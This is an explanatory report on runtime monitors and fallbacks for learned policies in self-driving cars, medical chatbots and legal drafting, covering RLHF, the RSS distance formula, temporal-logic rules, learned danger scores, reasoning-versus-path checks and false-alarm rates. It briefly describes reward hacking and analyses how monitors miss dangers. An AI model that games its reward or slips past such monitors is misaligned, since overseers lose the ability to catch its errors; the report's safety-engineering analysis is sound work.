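# Runtime monitors and fallbacks for learned policies in driving, healthcare and legal work

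## Learned policies, human feedback and the argument for a monitor

A runtime monitor runs alongside a system and checks whether what the system is doing, or is about to do, is dangerous. If the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback takes over, which can be a simpler controller, a person, or a default action such as braking. Engineers have long used this pairing, for example in watchdog timers that reset computers when they stop responding. Designers now use monitors and fallbacks with learned policies, including the neural networks that steer cars and the language models that draft medical or legal advice, because nobody can currently prove such a policy safe by inspecting it.

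A policy is a rule for deciding which action to take in a given state. RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to a textbook on training with human feedback, gives the notation π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. For a car, the state is roughly what the sensors register and the action is a path to follow. For a language model, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the text of the reply. In a learned policy, the rule comes from an optimisation procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the outputs score well on training data. No single parameter corresponds to a requirement a safety engineer could check, such as giving way to pedestrians.

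### How a policy learns

The simplest method is imitation. Developers collect demonstrations, which are records of what experts did, and adjust the policy until its output resembles them. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model of about 140 million parameters that began this way. It takes input from seven cameras and a laser scanner, and ten times a second it produces and scores 32 candidate paths for the next six seconds. The car follows the start of the best one until the next round. The American Arbitration Association and its international centre, AAA-ICDR (2025), trained an AI arbitrator for construction disputes on comparable material, namely past awards and examples labelled by experts. *International Arbitration*, a note on the launch by the law firm Akin Gump, puts the number of awards at more than 1,500. In medical chatbots, imitation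 is usually the first stage of a longer process. According to *PrivMedChat* (2026), it mainly teaches the style of the field, common patterns of clinical reasoning and a suitable tone.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the results of its own actions rather than by copying an expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulation, a reward function scores the result, and the optimiser makes the actions that led to high total scores more likely. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical agent trained this way at Google. The agent held consultations of up to 60 messages with a second language model playing the patient, who was sometimes deliberately difficult. An automatic rater scored each consultation on six qualities, including diagnostic accuracy, management and communication, and penalised safety-critical errors. On new cases with difficult patients,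 the share of consultations with an accurate diagnosis rose from 81.0% to 88.0%, and the rate of missed red flags (signs of a condition that needs urgent attention) fell by 31%. RAD, a driving system that Ren and colleagues cite, similarly learns by driving through three-dimensional scenes that its developers rebuilt from real logs.

Often nobody can write a reward function for what matters, such as a considerate consultation or a persuasive pleading, so developers turn to human feedback. Demonstrations are one kind, and Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, also list direct ratings, comparisons between alternatives and real-time corrections. Comparisons are the usual choice for language models because, as Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer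 from a bad one than to write a good one.

An annotator sees two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that the difference in scores predicts the annotators' choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the standard formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

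Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce answers that score highly. *PrivMedChat* describes these steps for medical dialogue and includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards answers that score highly but are bad, which is called reward hacking.

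*LexReward* (2026) applies this approach to law, with separate reward models for style, for legal elements such as facts and statutes, and for the chain of reasoning. Each one improved the policy on its own dimension, though the training pairs came from rubric scores and not from lawyers choosing between answers. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely reward models track human judgement in law, using 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese. The best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the answer that human checkers had confirmed as better in 86.85% of pairs. In a small double-blind check, human agreement on such pairs was around 80%. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer is only the better of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

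In driving, feedback also comes from takeovers, when the driver assumes control and the log records what the car was doing, when the driver stepped in and what the driver did instead. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, reviews several ways to use such records. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for states that the learner has reached. HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take over. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so it does not need to assume that the human's correction was nearly optimal. Ren and colleagues collected 11,162 takeover segments from Chinese cities. Plain imitation of these segments raised the success rate in reconstructed scenes from 70.87% to 75.30%, while a method that accounted for late and unnecessary takeovers reached 81.60%.

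### Why a good average is no guarantee

All these methods optimise an average. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, in which each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 trips and failing in it loses 1,000 points. Failing every time then lowers the average by 0.01 points per trip. A policy that always fails there but gains 0.02 points per trip through smoother ordinary driving has the higher average, so the optimiser will favour it.

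Designers can raise the penalty, which helps with dangers they have thought of and that occur in training. A situation absent from the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution, contributes nothing to the average, and the policy's action in it is an extrapolation that no one has scored. Imitation learning has the same weakness, because the optimiser averages the error over the demonstrations, and careful experts seldom get into the states from which a policy most needs to recover.

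The trained systems above improved on average but still leave many failures. A 31% cut in missed red flags means more than two thirds of them are still missed, and a success rate of 81.60% means failure in nearly one in five reconstructed scenes. A patient or passenger cannot learn from either figure whether their own case is one of the failures.

### How a monitor differs from testing, safety training and audit

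Testing before release estimates how often a policy fails on a sample of cases. OpenAI, for example, uses rubrics that draw on the judgement of more than 260 physicians. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that these physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. But samples give weak evidence about rare events. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, so a developer who wants to claim less than one failure in 100,000 trips needs about 300,000 trips without a failure, under conditions that match real use.

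Safety training changes the policy itself, by adding penalties or examples that make dangerous outputs less likely, while a monitor leaves the policy unchanged. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on simulated motorway merging in which the experimenters did not retrain the policy to accommodate the safety filter. The filter replaced the policy's action only when that action violated the active safety condition, and it chose the available action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle. The experimenters measured closeness instead of counting collisions because collisions are too rare in short simulations to show a change.

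Audits happen after the event. OpenAI tracks possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health answers across billions of messages a week, and reports that the rate of responses with at least one flagged issue fell by 71% in two months. The company calls these tracking tools monitors, but the rate measures past answers and doesn't help someone who has just read a wrong one.

In this report, a runtime monitor acts on an individual case while there is still time to change the outcome. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, defines it as software that observes the system and automatically detects dangerous violations of a safety specification, which is a checkable statement of what counts as dangerous. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the planner proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the vehicle's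 state and mission progress over the next several steps. If any predicted state violates a safety condition or makes the mission infeasible, the monitor rejects the command, and the vehicle keeps to its lane and slows down. The other safeguards remain necessary. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on driving models that describe their intended manoeuvres, presents runtime monitoring as a complement to verification before deployment, for cases where that verification is insufficient.

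### Fail-safe and fail-operational

What a fallback must do depends on whether the system is allowed to stop. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that engineers used the terms "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" loosely, and proposed stricter definitions based on the safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A system is fail-safe for a given combination of faults if it stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition that maintains a safe state. It is fail-operational if it stays in a safe state and still performs its function at least as well as normal. It is fail-degraded if its function continues at reduced performance, as when a car with a damaged engine can still be driven home slowly.

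Their example is an electronic steering system with two motors. If motor A develops a fault and switches itself to zero torque, the motor has failed safe, but the safety of the steering then depends on motor B. The steering is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque it needs, and fail-degraded if motor B can supply only enough to steer safely with less force. A legal drafting tool can usually withhold an answer with little harm, but a car at motorway speed needs steering and brakes until it stops, so something else must take over the work of any component that shuts down.

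The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Stolte and colleagues argue that this state is not necessarily safe, because the remaining risk may exceed what is acceptable, for example when a car stops in a busy lane. They also assume in their definitions that the specification is adequate and that the designers have accounted for every technical limitation. That assumption fails for a learned policy, which can steer into danger because the scene is unfamiliar, even when every component works.

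### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on a monitor and a fallback has the following form.

1. Designers can specify dangerous behaviour in a form that a machine can check.
2. The monitor detects dangerous behaviour early enough for the fallback to prevent harm.
3. A safe fallback exists whenever the monitor acts.
4. The monitor and the fallback do not fail together with the policy.
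5. All this holds in the deployed system, and it still holds after each update.

Therefore the system can be acceptably safe although nobody has verified the policy.

"Acceptably" refers to a threshold of risk, and each premise holds to a degree that someone has to establish, normally in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Suppose that a policy behaves dangerously once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor and fallback avert the harm in 99 of every 100 such events. Harm then occurs once in a million hours, plus any harm from false alarms, when the fallback brakes or withholds treatment for no reason. The figure of 99 in 100 has to come from situations in which the policy fails. If fog hides a pedestrian from the policy and the monitor uses the same camera, the monitor may miss the pedestrian too, which is a common-cause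 failure that premise 4 excludes. A high detection rate in clear weather is little evidence that the monitor would work in that case.

The remaining premises are no easier to secure. Lukina warns that monitors may not recognise dangers beyond their specification, which limits what premise 1 can deliver. Premise 2 requires the monitor to detect danger in time to prevent harm, so even a correct alarm fails if it comes too late. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system that verifies recovery manoeuvres before carrying them out, illustrates the difficulty with premise 3. When no manoeuvre passes the check, the car brakes conservatively, which does not carry the same assurance as a verified manoeuvre. As for premise 5, Ren and colleagues retrained the part of their model that plans the car's path. After such an update, evidence of how the monitor performed with the old policy does not establish how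 it will perform with the new one.

The premises are harder to satisfy in some sectors than in others. In driving, danger can develop within seconds, a collision cannot be undone, and a vehicle built to drive without human supervision must provide its own fallback. In healthcare, the time available ranges from moments for an automatic device to weeks for a treatment plan, only some injuries heal, and the usual fallback is a clinician, if one is present and attentive. Legal work mostly takes days or months, many errors can be corrected until someone files or relies on the document, and a qualified person can normally step in. In the procedure that AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* describes, for example, the parties check the machine's analysis and a human arbitrator evaluates the outcome before issuing the award.

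## Specifying dangerous behaviour so that a machine can check it

Premise 1 requires designers to specify dangerous behaviour in a form that a machine can check. A usable specification refers to things the monitor can obtain while the system runs, such as a distance, the contents of a flask or the text of a draft. "Drive carefully" does not qualify, because no program can evaluate it from sensor readings. A specification usually takes one of three forms: a physical rule derived from mechanics, a rule over time written in temporal logic, or a danger score that a model learns from examples.

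### A physical rule: the minimum following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, proposed a set of physical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and expressed it as five driving rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

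To turn the first rule into mathematics, they considered the worst case that a following driver should reasonably expect. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time. The minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

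or zero if this expression is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b_r is the lowest rate at which the rear car then brakes.
- b_f is the highest rate at which the front car brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during its response time of ρ = 0.5 s, then brakes at b_r = 4 m/s². The front car brakes at b_f = 8 m/s² from the start. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.125 m to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m.

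RSS classes the situation as dangerous when the gap falls below this value, even if nothing has happened yet. The rear car must then accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during the half-second response time, and afterwards brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front. Every dangerous episode begins at a gap that was safe a moment earlier, and a safe gap is defined so that the required braking is enough. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the result as a theorem for formal verification. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error that Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe found in the original derivation.

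The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_f. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m and the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 m, so a car following at 40.4 m could hit it. A higher b_f would cover this case but require longer gaps. In the extreme, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, which here requires a gap of 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

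RSS suits a monitor because it does not depend on how the policy works. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* claims that a car under RSS will never cause an accident, whatever its driving policy. That claim depends on the assumed values, on accurate measurements of distance and speed, and on the model's own definition of who causes an accident. The car can still be in an accident that others cause. The original RSS paper points out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent all of them from hitting it.

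### Rules over time

A monitor can check a following distance from a single snapshot, but many traffic rules concern a sequence of events. For example, a car passes another on the right if it is behind, then alongside on the right, then in front. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing such sequences. It combines ordinary connectives such as "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒) with operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left" as examples.

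Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic. One of these rules forbids a driver to speed up while being overtaken. For a car i and another car j, their translation is

□( right(i, j) ∧ near(i, j) ⇒ ¬accelerating(i) )

The formula means that whenever car i is to the right of car j and near it, car i is not accelerating. The researchers defined "near" as closer than 3 m and "accelerating" as more than 0.5 m/s². Software then converted the formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the scene at each time step and registers any violation.

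Exceptions go into the part before the arrow. For example, the ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic. The researchers found no legal figure for "dense", so they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 m. For overtaking at a "substantially higher" speed, they used a margin of 10 km/h that courts had set for lorries. They also found two rules that conflict. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn, and the regulations contain no order of priority between the two. The designer of a monitor has to settle such questions in advance rather than as they arise, as human drivers do.

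The choice of logic affects which rules a monitor can check. According to *TR2MTL* (2024), linear temporal logic cannot express how long something lasts, while metric and signal temporal logic can. A monitor can never observe a violation of "eventually leave the junction", because the car might still leave later, but it can check "leave the junction within 20 seconds". Signal temporal logic can also measure how close a system is to breaking a rule. For example, a car travelling at 47 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h has a margin of 3 km/h.

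### A danger score learned from examples

Physical and temporal rules require someone to state what the danger is. When nobody can, designers can collect examples, label them safe or dangerous, and train a model to score new cases. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Drive the Thoughts* cites some detectors that learn signs of a robot policy's failure from labelled movements, and others that score how much a situation differs from familiar ones.

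A learned score relies on labelled examples instead of a written specification. An engineer cannot read its boundary between safe and dangerous as they could read a rule about following distance, and the score is an extrapolation for any case unlike the labelled ones. Scores for unfamiliarity have a different weakness, which is that they can miss dangers in familiar situations and flag unfamiliar situations that are harmless.

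*Drive the Thoughts* also tests whether a policy can supply its own specification. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, writes a short explanation of its intended manoeuvre along with each planned path. The proposed monitor checks whether the path carries out that manoeuvre. The researchers first reviewed 150 explanations by hand and judged 50 unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. One proposed moving left to overtake when a car was coming the other way. Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but most mismatched paths were safe and some unsafe paths matched. A deployed monitor would also have to recognise unreliable explanations without human help.

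### Turning written rules into monitors

Many safety rules already exist as sentences written for people. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, built a system that turns laboratory rules into monitors for robots. One such rule states that hydrochloric acid must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite, the main ingredient of bleach. A language model converts the rule into a record with six fields:

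- the type of constraint, here chemical incompatibility
- the two substances
- the actions to which the rule applies, here pouring, transferring and mixing
- the condition to check, namely that the destination container does not already hold an incompatible substance
- the severity, here high
- the response, here to block the action.

A compiler validates the record and selects a matching check from a library. It rejects any record it cannot turn into a working check. While the robot works, the monitor runs without the language model. It compares each proposed action with the current contents, volumes and temperatures of the containers, then passes, modifies or blocks the action.

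In simulation, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of episodes with LabGuard's monitors and in 39.5% with monitors compiled from the same language model before task-specific training. Both figures come from monitored robots, so the difference measures the benefit of better translation, not the benefit of having a monitor.

In a separate test, LabGuard caught 41 of 70 unsafe scenarios. When the researchers replaced the language model's records with correct ones, the monitors caught 54, so 13 misses came from errors in translation. The remaining 16 scenarios involved dangers for which the library had no check, such as reactions that release heat. Even with perfect translation, the library therefore limits detection to 77% of these scenarios, far below the 99 in 100 assumed in the previous section's example. With the correct records, the monitors also raised false alarms in 4 of 30 safe scenarios.

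### Commands that are safe now but make the journey impossible

LabGuard's chemical checks concern the immediate effect of an action. Other commands cause no problem at first but make the task impossible later. For example, a route planner might skip a required stop or choose a detour that will use up the fuel, even though the car keeps a safe distance from everything around it.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* uses a two-part specification. The first part sets a minimum distance to other vehicles, time to collision and margin to the road edge. The second lists the checkpoints, destination, restricted areas and remaining fuel budget. The monitor checks its predictions against both.

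The researchers ran 108 simulated journeys per method and injected faults into the planner's commands. Without a monitor, 44% of journeys succeeded. Monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and at most 48% of their journeys succeeded. The two-part specification detected 59% of the faults and raised success to 73%. A monitor that applied the mission rules only to the current state detected 41%, but success stayed at 44% because it often intervened too late.

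The researchers injected the same kinds of fault that their specification covers: skipped checkpoints, restricted areas and exhausted budgets. The results therefore show the benefit of adding requirements that designers have thought of, but give no estimate for other faults. The added requirements also caused the monitor to reject between 1% and 11% of feasible commands on journeys without faults, depending on how far ahead it looked.

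### Three hard cases

Suppose a lorry has stopped in a car's lane beside a solid centre line. A designer can easily write "always stay on your side of a solid line", but a car that obeys this rule may wait behind the lorry indefinitely. The fifth rule of Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* requires a car to avoid a sudden obstacle by moving into the next lane, even if it breaks a rule about lane lines, provided it does not cause another collision. But a stopped lorry is an obstruction, not an emergency, so this rule does not clearly apply.

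The designer could add an exception for when the lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear. The designer must then define "blocked" to include a broken-down lorry but not one waiting in a queue, and set a distance for "clear". For cars driving towards each other, RSS adds up the distances both need to stop. With the response time and acceleration used above, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², a car at 5 m/s and an oncoming car at 15 m/s need 47 m between them to stop in time. Completing the pass would take more room. This physical rule directly measures the danger of oncoming traffic, for which the solid line is a stand-in.

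A monitor can easily compare a drug dose with a limit, but the right limit varies between patients. Someone who has taken opioids for years may need a dose that could kill someone who has never taken them, so a single limit would either block correct treatment for the first patient or miss a fatal error for the second. The designer can make the limit depend on the patient's history, if the record contains it. A learned score may not solve the problem, because a model trained mostly on ordinary prescriptions is likely to treat a rare dose as dangerous.

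In the legal example, a draft cites a real judgment for a point that the judgment does not support. A program that only checks whether the judgment exists would pass the citation. A designer could write the rule "every cited case supports the claim attached to it" in temporal logic, but a lawyer or a learned model would still have to decide whether each case supports its claim.

### Breaking a rule and causing harm

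People often break formal rules without causing harm. Esterle and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of merging traffic and found that drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In about one lane change in four, the driver left too little room for the car behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that the United States has about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. The figures come from different roads, but a rate of 8% is almost five minutes in every hour, so nearly all such violations must end without a death. A monitor that braked hard at each one would mostly interrupt harmless driving, and the braking could itself cause a collision.

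Harm can also occur when no one breaks the rule. A car can keep the full RSS distance and still hit a car ahead that brakes harder than the formula assumes. A standard dose can injure a patient whose kidneys cannot clear the drug. A legal filing can misuse a real judgment and still pass every check that the judgment exists.

If a specification leaves out a danger, designers need to add a rule or widen a boundary, because better sensors will not help. If it covers too much harmless behaviour, they can add exceptions or adjust the numbers. Recordings of ordinary behaviour help to find this second kind of error. Esterle and colleagues used them to correct their definitions, reasoning that a rule drivers broke nearly all the time was probably written wrongly.

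### If nobody can write the rule

A more basic objection to premise 1 is that developers rely on human feedback where nobody can define good behaviour, so it may seem that nobody can write a specification for the monitor there either.

The usual reply is that a monitor's specification only has to separate unacceptable behaviour from the rest, whereas a reward function has to rank all behaviour, including two good answers to the same question. RSS, for example, can identify a gap that is too short without defining comfortable or courteous driving. Similarly, a developer who cannot define a good consultation can still forbid prescribing a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.

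This reply is convincing when the worst outcomes can be recognised from physical measurements or reliable records. It is weaker for language, where a fluent, polite answer can contain a serious error, such as a missed symptom or a misstated judgment. Detecting such an error takes much of the same understanding that the policy needs, so designers are likely to use a learned score. That score also depends on human labels, so a common annotator mistake can affect both the policy and its monitor.

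Designers can avoid part of this problem by writing a rule that covers more than the dangerous behaviour. A law firm could, for example, require a lawyer to check every draft that cites a case. The monitor then only has to detect a citation, and the lawyer can read the cited judgment and catch any misuse of it. But the lawyer must also check every draft in which the citations are correct.

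## Detecting danger early enough

Premise 2 requires the monitor to detect dangerous behaviour early enough for the fallback to prevent harm. Whether this holds depends on how many dangers the monitor flags and how early it flags them. The time available has to cover the monitor's computation, the handover and the fallback's response. In the previous section's example of following distance, the rear car had a response time of 0.5 s and needed a gap of 40.4 m. If a monitor adds 0.2 s, the same formula gives a required gap of 46.7 m.

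The warning time also depends on what the monitor observes. The monitor can observe the policy's inputs, proposed action, internal signals or stated reasoning, or predict the outcome of the action.

### Inputs

An input monitor compares sensor data with familiar data, a task engineers call out-of-distribution detection. A common tool is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on ordinary driving images, it reconstructs similar images well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene. SelfOracle, a detector of this type, raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold.

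Such a monitor can warn well in advance, since a car may enter fog minutes before the policy makes a mistake. But it does not examine what the policy does. *Drive the Thoughts* tested two versions of SelfOracle on the 100 Alpamayo 1.5 paths with reliable explanations. With a threshold meant to flag about 5% of ordinary images, one version flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe paths and 16 of the 91 safe ones. The other flagged 3 safe paths and no unsafe ones. Even the better result may be partly due to the simulator, which distorts images when the car leaves the recorded route.

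### The proposed action

A monitor can instead check an action before the vehicle carries it out, as the mission-level monitor in the previous section does. This catches actions that break a written rule, even in unfamiliar scenes, but misses dangers that the rule omits or the sensors do not register. The warning time cannot exceed the length of the plan, which is 6.4 s for Alpamayo 1.5, and predictions of other road users' positions get worse towards the end of that period.

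Cruder checks ignore the car's planned path and use only the traffic around it. *Drive the Thoughts* includes a monitor that raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds at its current speed. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and 33 of the 91 safe ones. Without the planned path, the monitor cannot distinguish a car about to brake from one about to accelerate.

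### Internal signals

Many policies trained by reinforcement learning compute a Q-value for each available action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking it. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, describes a monitor called SMARLA that uses these values to group situations into abstract states. A second model then predicts from the sequence of abstract states so far whether a safety violation will follow. SMARLA does not need the policy's camera images or other inputs, so the same method works for policies with different sensors. But Q-values are the policy's own estimates, so if it greatly overestimates the Q-value of a dangerous action, its Q-values may look much as they do in a safe situation.

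Another internal signal is disagreement between copies of a policy trained from different random starting points. Developers treat a wide spread in the copies' actions as a sign of uncertainty. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) tested this with five copies of a policy for a robot arm. The monitor gave a random unsafe case a higher danger score than a random safe one 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the policy failed in familiar conditions, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

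### Agreement between reasoning and action

For the results in the previous section, people compared a driving model's planned path with its written explanation. *Drive the Thoughts* then tested whether software could do the same.

The main difficulty is that the text refers to lanes while the path is a list of coordinates. In one case the text described a small move to the left, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved to the right. Relative to its lane, the car had moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it, as described. A lane-aware monitor therefore works out the car's position in its lane from a detailed map and passes it, with the text and the path, to a second model, the judge. The judge scores the match from 1 to 5, and the monitor raises an alarm at 1 or 2.

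The researchers tried four judges on the same 100 paths:

| Judge | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo 1.5 produces a new plan every 0.1 s. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 75 m before the DeepSeek judge returns a result, and the Qwen judge returns one long after the planned path has ended. Jev, which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, is almost fast enough to check every plan but flags twice as many safe paths as Claude does. A monitor may not need to check every plan, because consecutive plans overlap by several seconds, but the researchers did not determine how often it should check.

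The monitor missed the two unsafe paths that matched their explanations, whichever judge it used. The lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10 of a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, depending on the judge. The researchers scored recorded plans, so the results do not show whether acting on the alarms would have made driving safer.

### The predicted outcome

A monitor can also learn to predict how an action will turn out. Ahmed and Begum built TAIL-Safe for a robot arm whose policy imitates 45 human demonstrations of each of two tasks. In one, the arm picks a particular sweet from a cluttered table, and in the other it also places the sweet in a bowl.

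TAIL-Safe first computes a short-term score h(s, a) for the current state s and proposed action a. The score combines three conditions: the camera can see the object, the image resembles the training images, and the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network adjusts the weights as the task proceeds, because the gripper inevitably hides the object when it closes. A longer-term score Q then estimates the worst short-term score on the way to the end of the task:

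Q(s_t, a_t) = min( h(s_t, a_t), γ·Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) )

Here t is the current time step, a_{t+1} is the policy's next action, and γ is a discount factor for later steps. Unlike SMARLA's Q-values, which add up rewards, this score depends on the worst moment, since one dropped object is enough to fail the task. If Q is negative, TAIL-Safe makes up to ten attempts to adjust the action so that Q is at least zero, and stops the arm if they all fail.

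To learn Q, the monitor needs examples of failure. The researchers made a simulated copy of the workspace from 100 photographs and recorded about 500 disturbed runs per task, about 40% of which failed. They then tested the system with objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30°. In 200 simulated and 50 real runs per task, the policy succeeded 20% to 25% of the time alone and every time with TAIL-Safe. Some of the reported percentages cannot be exact, since 25.0% of 50 runs would be 12.5 successes. By the 3/n rule from the first section, 50 real runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

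In a separate analysis of recorded runs, TAIL-Safe missed 0.84% of unsafe cases, flagged 1.58% of safe ones, and gave 410 ms of warning. That was enough to correct a robot arm, but a car at 20 m/s travels 8.2 m in that time. Looking ahead helped most when the current state seemed fine but the run later failed; in those states, Q separated safe from unsafe runs about three times as well as h did. The predictions became unreliable when objects moved further than in training. The simulated copy also slightly overestimated success, predicting it for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

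### Choosing a controller by context

The monitors above judge one policy. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, built a monitor that chooses among up to 15 neural-network controllers for a simulated car, or switches to a slow fail-safe controller if it trusts none of them. The monitor observes the context, which consists of the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at a junction, and the distance to other road users. For each controller c and context ξ, it estimates

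P(violation | c, ξ) = σ(θ_c · ξ)

where σ is the logistic function from the first section and θ_c is a list of learned weights. It picks the controller with the lowest estimate.

The weights come from a contextual bandit, a method that learns by trial and error which option works best in each situation. In each round, the algorithm picks the pairing of controller and context it is most uncertain about, runs a simulation, and records whether the car broke the safety specification. Each monitor learned from 1,000 rounds.

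In one experiment, each of the 15 controllers had trained in a different context, and the tests used only those contexts. Averaging the controllers' outputs led to violations in more than half of the steering simulations and almost 90% of those with traffic and pedestrians. The contextual monitor kept the car within the specification in up to 80% of the steering simulations and up to 70% of those with traffic and pedestrians, if the designers accepted unnecessary switches to the fail-safe at a rate of up to 30%. When the tests included contexts in which no controller had trained, every method did badly, and switching to the fail-safe more readily only partly made up for it. When all the controllers had trained on the full range of contexts, choosing between them helped little in the steering task.

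The monitor chooses a controller in about 4.5 millionths of a second, and its warning can come long before a failure because rain usually starts before a controller fails in it. The monitor misses failures unrelated to the listed context features. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also prove that with more rounds the monitor approaches the best one of its type, provided the logistic formula is correct. This proof does not bound the rate of violations, because even the best monitor of this type may have only poor controllers to choose from.

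### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

All these monitors flag some safe behaviour, which matters more the rarer danger is. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor flags 99% of dangerous decisions and 0.1% of safe ones. On average, 100,000 decisions then produce

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 true alarms
- 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false alarms.

If one decision in 100,000 is dangerous, a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous decisions and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real. A policy that decides ten times a second makes 100,000 decisions in less than three hours, and its monitor would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Catching every dangerous decision would hardly change the ratio, because it would add only 0.01 true alarms per 100,000 decisions.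 For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many dangerous cases. In *Drive the Thoughts*, 9% of the paths were unsafe, and 28% of the best monitor's alarms were real. If only one path in 100,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 25,000 false alarms for each true one. At TAIL-Safe's error rates, there would be about 1,600. These figures are rough because false-alarm rates in ordinary operation may differ from those in a test set.

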